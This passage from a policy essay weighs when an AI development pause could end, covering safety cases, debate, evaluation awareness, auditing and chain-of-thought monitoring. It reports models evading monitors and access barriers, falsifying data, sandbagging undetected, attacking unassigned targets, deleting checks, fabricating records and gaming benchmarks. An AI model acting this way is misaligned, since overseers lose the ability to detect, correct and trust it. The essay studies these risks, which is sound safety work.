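Anthropic nevertheless paused work several times after dropping the promise, so a company can evidently stop without a rule that forces it to. It can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but wants the law to block training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would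 resemble Anthropic's old commitment but would also bind its competitors.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, defines danger much more precisely than safety. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level after it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and took control of the computer running it.

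At that level, the framework calls for stronger safeguards both during development and before release, and OpenAI has to decide whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards did. In one set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI relied on additional safeguards to catch the requests Astra failed to refuse, but it didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low.

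Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release. It also barred frontier training with live internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

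### Checks on the companies' own judgement

Outsiders had some information about these decisions but did not make them. Axios reported that OpenAI told the White House it planned to delay Astra, but OpenAI did so voluntarily. Inside the company, an advisory group may review decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sceptically describes the committee as supposedly able to halt a release.

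Independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses that OpenAI had missed, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on October 22, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed frontier training three weeks earlier. Anthropic, too, resumed most of its work before its planned independent review by METR.

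The companies also decided when to start a pause, and they could do so only after noticing a problem. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the company's earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If OpenAI had not disclosed its failure, Anthropic might have continued the same evaluations for much longer.

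## What would evidence of alignment have to show?

The companies that paused in 2026 restarted mostly because they had built better barriers. If a hold is to end because alignment has improved, someone has to specify what has improved, since people use "alignment progress" for three different claims. The handoff claim is that people can trust alignment research done by the AI systems available during the hold without checking every result. The next-step claim is that the next, somewhat more capable systems will be aligned. The full-range claim is that the method of aligning them will keep working at every later level of capability, up to superintelligence.

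Each claim supports a different decision. If the handoff claim is true, developers can stop reviewing each piece of research and let the AI systems work at their own speed. They still can't resume scaling, because even a perfectly honest system might not know how to align its successor. The next-step claim would let a regulator approve one training run. It doesn't depend on the handoff claim, since people could gather the evidence themselves. Only the full-range claim would justify ending a hold with no further stops at higher capability levels.

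These claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer announces that its newest model deceives users in 1% of test conversations, down from 5% for last year's model. This result covers one existing model on one set of tests. It gives modest support to the handoff claim, less to the next-step claim and almost none to the full-range claim, but a minister could easily take it as a reason to lift the hold altogether.

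### A safety case for one step up

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose unacceptable risks. A safety case sets out that explanation so that other people can challenge it. It begins with a top claim about a particular system in a particular setting. The writer splits this claim into sub-claims that would together establish it, and keeps splitting until each one could be supported by an experiment, a proof or an inspection. Where evidence is lacking, the writer states an assumption. A reviewer then checks whether each sub-claim is true and whether the top claim would follow if they all were.

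Suppose a hold has stopped development at system A, and the developer wants to train a slightly more capable system, B. The top claim might be that training B and using it for research in one isolated data centre for six months will not cause a catastrophe. That claim doesn't cover releasing B to the public or training anything beyond it.

Four of the sub-claims below are adapted from an assessment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. The final sub-claim, about containment, is included in case the others are wrong.

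| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward B for subverting its developers | Reviews of the training tasks, and small training runs with the same recipe | The full run produces the same habits as the small ones |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | Tests on partly trained versions of B, then on B itself | B behaves in tests as it does elsewhere |
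| B does not attempt subversion when staff use it | Records of real work, starting with very limited use | Reviewers recognise subversion when they see it |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt | Trials on models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive | B's visible reasoning still reflects how it reaches decisions |
| B could not escape or do lasting damage even if it tried | Attacks on the defences by A and by partly trained versions of B | B is not much better at attacking than the systems that tested the defences |

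The developer can't fill in this table all at once. Before training, the evidence can only come from A, the small runs and the training plan, so a regulator would need to give approval in stages, first to start the run, then to continue it, and then to let staff use the result. Staged approval would also answer the criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that alignment researchers tend to write safety cases to justify a system that already exists. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

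Having several sub-claims helps less than it may seem to, because they can fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that B is misaligned and passes every test, and a 10% chance that the containment would fail against a determined attack (both figures are made up). If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.5%. But a system that can fool its testers is probably also unusually good at escaping. In the worst case, the containment fails whenever B has fooled the testers, and the combined risk is 5%, ten times as high. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether one hidden fault in B could defeat several sub-claims at once.

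### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases covering frontier reinforcement learning. Each safety case should address alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. A different team member writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff later discover a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

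The guidelines also include measures to keep the evidence reliable. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested and to set a level above which work cannot proceed, The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors would lose their best way to see what it plans to do. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by experiment, for example by repeating the training with one component removed, and OpenAI should publish the findings.

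The dissent report and the plan for invalidated cases improve on the conditions OpenAI used in its earlier pauses. But the company's executives still make the final decision, and the guidelines do not cover internal use or public release. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

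In November, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and so relied heavily on security and sandboxing. In the example above, that means the argument for safety depends mostly on the containment row. A developer could reasonably rely on containment to train B if B were only slightly better than A at breaking out. The developer would then have shown that B was safe to train under those containment measures, which is a much weaker finding than that B was aligned.

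### When could AI systems take over alignment research?

Joshua Clymer's essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) sets two conditions for handing safety research over to AI systems. The systems have to be good enough at the research to replace the people doing it, and people need adequate grounds to believe that the systems will do it properly when nobody is checking.

Meeting the capability condition takes more than high coding scores, because alignment research also includes choosing which questions to study and noticing when an impressive result rests on a bad argument. The AI systems don't have to be infallible, since a fair comparison is with human researchers working to the same deadline, who also make mistakes. But the systems' errors must not all be in the same direction, as they might be if every copy shared a blind spot.

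People could meet the trust condition by showing that the systems want to do the work honestly, or that they couldn't get away with sabotage. Whichever they show has to remain true until the research is finished. Evidence from a week of supervised work is of limited use if the systems will spend a year unsupervised, discussing their own goals and designing their successors.

People can hand alignment research over to AI and still decide for themselves whether to build the next system. OpenAI holds that AI should not improve itself fully autonomously until this is safe, and that the decision to allow it must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choice, as BusinessToday reports in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A regulator could accept the handoff claim and still require people to approve each training run.

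**A safety case based on debate.** Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* as the first detailed safety case sketch to rest on a system's trustworthiness, rather than on its inability to cause harm or on outside controls. They imagine an AI system that does research at slightly above human ability and might sabotage its developer by producing false results. It works in an offline data centre on questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and its operators then reset the data centre.

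The developer trains this system through debate. One copy, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. A simulated human judge rules on the final sub-question, and training rewards the debaters accordingly. The purpose is to make honesty the winning strategy even when no human could check the whole answer. The safety case has four main claims:

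1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the remaining errors are as harmful as possible. If the system takes 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, the developer should expect about ten errors. The fourth claim then requires that ten bad actions, coordinated by a system intent on harm, would not be enough to cause a disaster.

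Some premises remain unproven. The largest gap concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a rewarding strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a model trained to debate might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide. Its scores would level off and training would appear complete, even though it had never debated as well as it could. One idea for detecting this is to keep training one debater while holding the other fixed, and see whether the fixed one starts losing. Nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. It is also uncertain whether ordinary training would find the best strategies in a reasonable time, because the supporting mathematical results concern much simpler games.

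Another premise is that dishonest debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side has the computing power to find. The paper expresses optimism that a new debate format avoids this problem, but the safety case would need a proof. The format also requires stability, meaning that small changes in the estimated probabilities must not change the final answer. The paper offers no evidence for this and leaves that part of the argument blank. Without stability, the system would return no answer to the affected questions, making it less useful but not more dangerous.

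Human judgement is another weak point. Judges' random mistakes average out during training, but the model learns to exploit a bias that all the judges share. Researchers can check judges against known answers in mathematics, though a judge who does well there may do badly on questions about research strategy. In the experiments available in 2025, debate improved accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but had not done so when the judge had much the same information.

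Finally, the argument works only where the stakes of each decision are low. If a single decision can do harm of at most ρ and the developer retrains the system after every *k* decisions, then ρ × *k* has to be small compared with everything at stake. A wasted experiment meets that test. A report concluding that it is safe to end the hold does not, because one false conclusion could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The proposal adds repeated debates for the system's final papers and would allow a paper to be used only if it survived all of them. That makes an error less likely but doesn't reduce the damage it would do. People should therefore keep checking the report that recommends resuming, even after they have handed over the research behind it.

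The authors did not think anyone could yet make a strong case along these lines. Their sketch also assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman, so even a completed version would not settle the full-range claim.

### All the evidence comes from weaker systems

The three claims differ in how far they extend beyond what researchers can test. The handoff claim is about systems that already exist, so researchers can study them directly, although no test fully reproduces handing over real authority. The next-step claim requires extrapolating from A to B until B exists. The full-range claim covers systems that may be many generations away and work on different principles.

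Developers already extrapolate this way. While OpenAI's largest training run was on hold in August, the company used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Smaller runs are informative if bad behavior appears at both scales, but they would miss behavior that only a more capable model can develop, such as deception too elaborate for the smaller one.

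OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives a reason to expect abilities that nobody predicted. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token (a short piece of text), so lower is better. On OpenAI's internal code, it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability given to the correct token rose only from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the mathematical model. OpenAI could measure that improvement but could not predict which abilities would come with it. It expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. It also expects today's main methods of auditing alignment to deteriorate further.

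**Irving's case for theory.** Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate paper, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and has since co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligence. In an interview recorded in June 2026, he told Tom Reed that the companies' plans might work but nobody had a strong argument that they would. He expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than the people supervising them. Until then, a person can usually recognise a bad answer, and training can correct it. Afterwards, a bad answer may earn a reward because it convinces people, and no existing data comes from that situation.

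He illustrates the danger with Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, and it did this fairly well. But when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Its good behaviour had not carried over to the new task. The team could see what had gone wrong and change the training, but a serious failure in a superintelligent system might leave no chance to do so.

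Irving wants to supplement experiments on frontier models with theory, and with small experiments that recreate the problems of supervising something smarter than the supervisor. A theorem can cover systems that nobody has built. For example, theorists have proved that a judge limited to quick computation can settle a large class of problems by listening to a debate, including some whose solutions would take exponentially long to check. The result holds however much more capable the debaters are than the judge, but it assumes that they play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Real systems don't meet these assumptions, so researchers still have to show that something similar holds for trained models.

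Theory can be useful without producing a complete proof of safety. It might show that one family of training methods fails at a particular obstacle while another gets past it, and a regulator could then refuse to approve runs that use the failing method. Irving thinks AI companies have neglected theory because trial and error has worked so well for them. He also expects AI to make the work much faster, since models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. The main limitation is that mathematicians reason about a simplified version of training, and a real model may differ from that version in a way nobody has noticed.

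The opposing view is that developers can advance in small steps, so they never need to extrapolate very far. If system B is only slightly more capable than system A, most of what researchers know about A should also be true of B, and they can test B in isolation before using it widely. Once B has proved trustworthy, it can help supervise the next system, C. Each supervisor is then almost as capable as the system it supervises, even when both have surpassed people. Some of this optimism comes from a belief that good behaviour generalises. Irving recalls Dario Amodei arguing, in about 2018, that a developer could train a model to behave well, scale it up and expect the good behaviour to continue.

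OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes such a policy, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, or how well people and automated monitors can detect a model's mistakes and unsafe behaviour. This is a sensible first criterion because moving in small steps is safe only if somebody notices when a step goes wrong.

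GPT-6.1 Astra, the minor update that OpenAI held back in September, shows that alignment can get worse even with a small update. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. A reviewer who relied on GPT-6 Astra's better results to judge its successor would have been wrong. But OpenAI found the problem in testing before release, which also supports the view that developers can correct problems as they go.

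Failures that the tests miss are the greater concern, because the risk accumulates with each step. If each step carries a 2% chance of a serious undetected failure, the chance of at least one in ten steps is about 18%. A small gain in capability can also involve a large change in the system. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said there might be several paradigm shifts on the way to superintelligence. Evidence about one kind of system may reveal little about a successor with a different design.

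Small steps therefore offer a reasonable basis for approving B while people can still judge B's work for themselves and shut it down if necessary. They don't avoid Irving's phase shift, because at some step the new system's work will be too hard for people to judge. From then on, people have to rely on A's account of whether B is aligned. That requires the handoff claim to be true of A, so developers would have to establish it before taking that step.

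## How well can present tests tell an aligned model from one that only appears aligned?

Before people rely on an AI system's judgement of its successor, they need tests that a misaligned system would fail. Present tests catch a good deal of misbehaviour that models make little effort to hide. They are much worse at showing that a model is hiding nothing, because newer models often recognise when they are being tested and put less of their thinking into the text that monitors read.

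### How much a pass is worth

Passing a test is evidence of alignment only if a misaligned model would have been less likely to pass. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned, and that aligned models always pass. If a misaligned model passes each test with probability *q*, and the tests are independent, the chance that the model is misaligned after *n* passes is

0.2*q*ⁿ / (0.2*q*ⁿ + 0.8).

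If misaligned models pass half the time, five passes bring the chance below 1%. If they pass 95% of the time, it takes 63.

Tests are rarely independent, though. In the last row of the table, half of all misaligned models recognise every test and behave well throughout, while the rest pass each test half the time. Five tests expose nearly all the models that can't recognise them. Further tests add almost nothing, because they all miss the models that can.

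| How misaligned models perform | Chance of misalignment after 1 pass | After 5 | After 20 | After 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They pass each test half the time | 11.1% | 0.8% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| They pass each test 95% of the time | 19.2% | 16.2% | 8.2% | 0.98% |
| Half recognise every test, and the rest pass half the time | 15.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The assumption that aligned models always pass is also generous. Real aligned models can fail tests through carelessness or confusion, and a misaligned model that is trying to look good might fail less often. If aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned models 95%, five passes raise the chance of misalignment from 20% to about 25%. A regulator therefore needs an estimate of how often misaligned models pass each test. Researchers can measure this only on models they know are misaligned, usually because they made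 them that way.

### Behavioural tests and evaluation awareness

Most of the published evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which developers give a model a chance to misbehave and record what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two that the company built after Astra finished training. In one, a safety monitor has just blocked a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the model encounters a barrier such as an access error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

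OpenAI also simulated Astra's use inside the company. It took 54,218 past coding tasks, kept each conversation up to its last turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending while another AI system imitated the tools. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge model asked to pick the real ending from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

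These improvements are harder to interpret because of evaluation awareness: a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently from how it otherwise would. In the simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had expressed suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could have recognised the test without saying so in its written reasoning.

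Apollo Research, which had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, was more sceptical. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

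The UK AI Security Institute did find misbehaviour, but it was hard to interpret. The Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it believed the targets weren't real. The Institute was reluctant to excuse the attacks for that reason, because other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

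A model's awareness that it is being tested can change its behaviour, according to a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its users, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more aware of the test, and more when they made it less aware. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

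A year later, a second experiment found that tests can also make models look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models handled warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

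The models' behaviour seemed to depend on what they guessed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings respected them 61.3% of the time. Those that wrongly thought it was about ignoring malicious instructions planted in their data respected only 22.8% of the warnings, presumably because they took the warnings for part of an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted their behaviour considerably in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

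A model's awareness that it is being tested can push results either way, so a regulator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Comparing tests with real use works better, but only for situations that come up often. A model rarely gets a real chance to escape or to corrupt the training of its successor, and a mistaken test result would do the most harm in those situations.

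Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, each generation of models detects tests more readily, by noticing inconsistent tool responses or obstacles that look contrived. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier Anthropic models. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words, so counting written mentions underestimates it.

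In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi tentatively agreed with the same rating for a later model. A low rating does not show that a model is aligned. A misaligned model might lack the ability or the opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so the rating could be right even if the tests are poor at detecting hidden misalignment.

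### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden objective and another tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. The model came to do whatever it predicted would score well, including things nobody had rewarded during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

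Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, using a combination of behavioural experiments, searches of the training data and interpretability. The fourth team, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. An outside auditor with only ordinary access to a company's model is in much the same position.

Because researchers know the right answer in these exercises, they can measure how often auditors miss a misaligned model. Four teams auditing one model give only a rough estimate of that rate. An objective planted by brief extra training may also be easier to find than one that develops over months of reinforcement learning. Still, a regulator could test its own auditors this way, by mixing deliberately misaligned models with the one under review and not telling the auditors which is which. If they missed the planted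 cases, their approval of the real candidate would be weak evidence that it is aligned.

Developers have since automated much of this searching, though usually on models without a planted objective. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the results, reports that Anthropic's main broad audit of Claude Mythos Preview ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. The model scored better than its predecessors on nearly every measure of safety and alignment, but its evaluation awareness was about 30% higher than in Claude Opus 4.6.

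OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes adversarial audits alongside fixed tests and monitoring. OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that the agents found models that used other people's credentials, deleted checks that blocked a task, and made up records without telling the user.

A discovery of this kind is solid evidence of a problem but, as HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* notes, it doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, since the model may be aligned or the auditors may have looked in the wrong places. More sessions help if the auditors were unlucky, but much less if the model recognises every session as an audit.

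### Interpretability

Interpretability could in principle get around evaluation awareness, because researchers examine the model's internal calculations and don't have to trust its behaviour. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, some of which people can label with concepts such as flattery or secrecy. Researchers can then check which patterns are active while the model works.

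Analysing a model's internal activity has already produced findings that observing its behaviour alone could not. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that is correct, the model was not simply ignorant of the rules, and explaining them more clearly would probably not be enough to stop it.

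It is much harder to use interpretability to show that a model has no hidden objective. Researchers can look only for patterns they have learned to label, and a model may represent a plan in a form they have never identified. Interpretability was one of several methods that worked in the 2025 auditing exercise, but no comparable result shows that it can rule out a hidden objective in a frontier model by itself.

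### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most frontier models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text has been some of the best evidence about misbehaviour. One critic of OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that investigators had few other ways to reconstruct what the company's models did during the July attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI found that monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra. In its tests, a monitor model tried to answer questions about Astra's behaviour after reading only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. When it read only the reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol for most text lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and often left out what the monitor needed. On some medical questions, a hint from the testers influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave an apparently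 unrelated justification.

Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one case, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a quiet room, as instructed, and still answered a history question correctly.

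These skills would make it easier for a misaligned model to hide. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. But a sensitive monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly every sabotage attempt. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text, so a harmful task that needs a lot of written thinking would probably still leave traces. However, the amount Astra can do without any written reasoning has grown considerably.

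OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concluded that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. OpenAI does not know why Astra's control over its reasoning improved. It is fairly confident that it did not reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and it doubts that a change in architecture was responsible. Astra uses a looped design, in which the model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. Several experts who spoke to Fortune still feared that other companies would copy this design and make reasoning harder to read. Zvi reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

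The decline also makes measurements of evaluation awareness less reliable, because researchers mostly detect it by reading what models write. If a future model mentions tests less often, its evaluation awareness may have fallen, or it may no longer show in the model's writing. In the second case, behavioural tests and reasoning monitors could both fail on the same model, which is the shared blind spot in the third row of the table. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment.

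### Why tests wear out

A test loses value once developers train a model against it. The training may teach the general lesson developers intended, such as reporting failures honestly, but it may also teach the model to recognise that kind of test and give the expected response. Both lessons raise the score. If training raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 50% to 95%, a regulator who once needed five passes now needs 63.

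This can happen even if no test question enters the training data. Developers who try twenty versions of a model and release the one with the best alignment score have selected for whatever produces that score. A similar problem arises when a model reasons about the grader during a test, and OpenAI suggests treating such tests much like ones the model saw during training.

Held-out tests, which developers keep away from training, help because a model can't have learned the answers. A good score then suggests that the intended lesson carried over to a new situation. This evidence weakens if developers respond to a failure by adjusting the training until the model passes, because they are then training against that test too. A regulator could keep its tests secret and replace them after each review. The tests would also have to differ in kind from those used in training, or the same shortcut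 might work on both. Secrecy doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test.

### Known failures and unknown ones

A held-out test was central to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which studied whether AI systems can improve alignment themselves. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help).

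For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results before trying again, but not the test questions. The researchers gave the agents no access to one further benchmark for each failure.

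For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also held up, with few exceptions, under Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to draw out misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

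The agents' result is less impressive against the human baseline than it sounds, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method that might score higher by chance. The monitors caught these cases, and none became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

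Another trial more closely resembled a hold, during which existing systems would have to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and raised its alignment score to 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Petri was both the training target and the measure of success, and the trial covered only the ten chosen failures.

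Repairing known failures provides some evidence about unknown ones. Results on the hidden benchmarks and the larger models show that the agents had done more than memorise answers. Variety seems to matter, because methods developed on just one benchmark did not generalise. It is reasonable to hope that training a model to be honest in several quite different settings also makes it more honest in a setting nobody thought to test.

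The evidence is weak, though, because each hidden benchmark measured the same failure that the agents were trying to fix. An agent also needs a score to improve, and nobody can score a failure they haven't noticed. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a test, yet become dangerous in their successors. Fixing one failure can also make others worse. The Sonnet 5 trial therefore rejected any method that significantly worsened one of its ten listed failures, but this check doesn't cover failures outside those ten.

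Researchers could test more directly whether repairing some failures also reduces others by repairing nine and measuring a tenth that nobody had tried to fix. If the tenth usually improved too, they would have more reason to expect the same of unidentified failures. In a related project, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict each generation's new failures from information about earlier generations. A hold would give researchers time to try this on existing generations and count the serious failures the forecasts would have missed.

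## Must society be ready as well as the AI systems?

Even a perfect alignment test would show only that a system does what its developers and users intend, and some of them may intend harm. A head of government could use an aligned system to plan a coup. Developers can train systems to refuse criminals, but this fails if criminals obtain a copy and remove that training. Mass disempowerment could also happen without bad intentions. Employers, armies and ministries could each replace people with systems that work as intended, until the owners of those systems no longer depended on anybody else's work or consent.

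Society's need to prepare is the main argument for adding conditions outside the laboratory to the exit criteria. FLI's 2025 statement already includes public buy-in as a condition, but people can accept a technology without being prepared for it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) urge governments to prepare directly, by reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Carlsmith agrees that a hold could give society time to prepare for biological attacks, AI-powered authoritarianism and mass disruption, but he warns advocates not to assume that a hold helps with these dangers in the same way it helps with misalignment.

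Anthropic has already applied this kind of condition to one product. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at hacking. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, the company considered general release too dangerous until the most important software was much more secure. The condition applied only to release, and Anthropic continued to develop new models.

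### How long is the adaptation buffer?

How much time society has to prepare depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities spread. When a frontier model first acquires one, few people can use it, and defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the period before the capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer."

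The buffer ends because any fixed level of performance gets cheaper to match each year, even as the best model costs more to train. Governments can restrict the most advanced systems while only a few companies can afford to build them. But helping a novice to engineer smallpox takes a fixed level of performance, which more and more developers will reach. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

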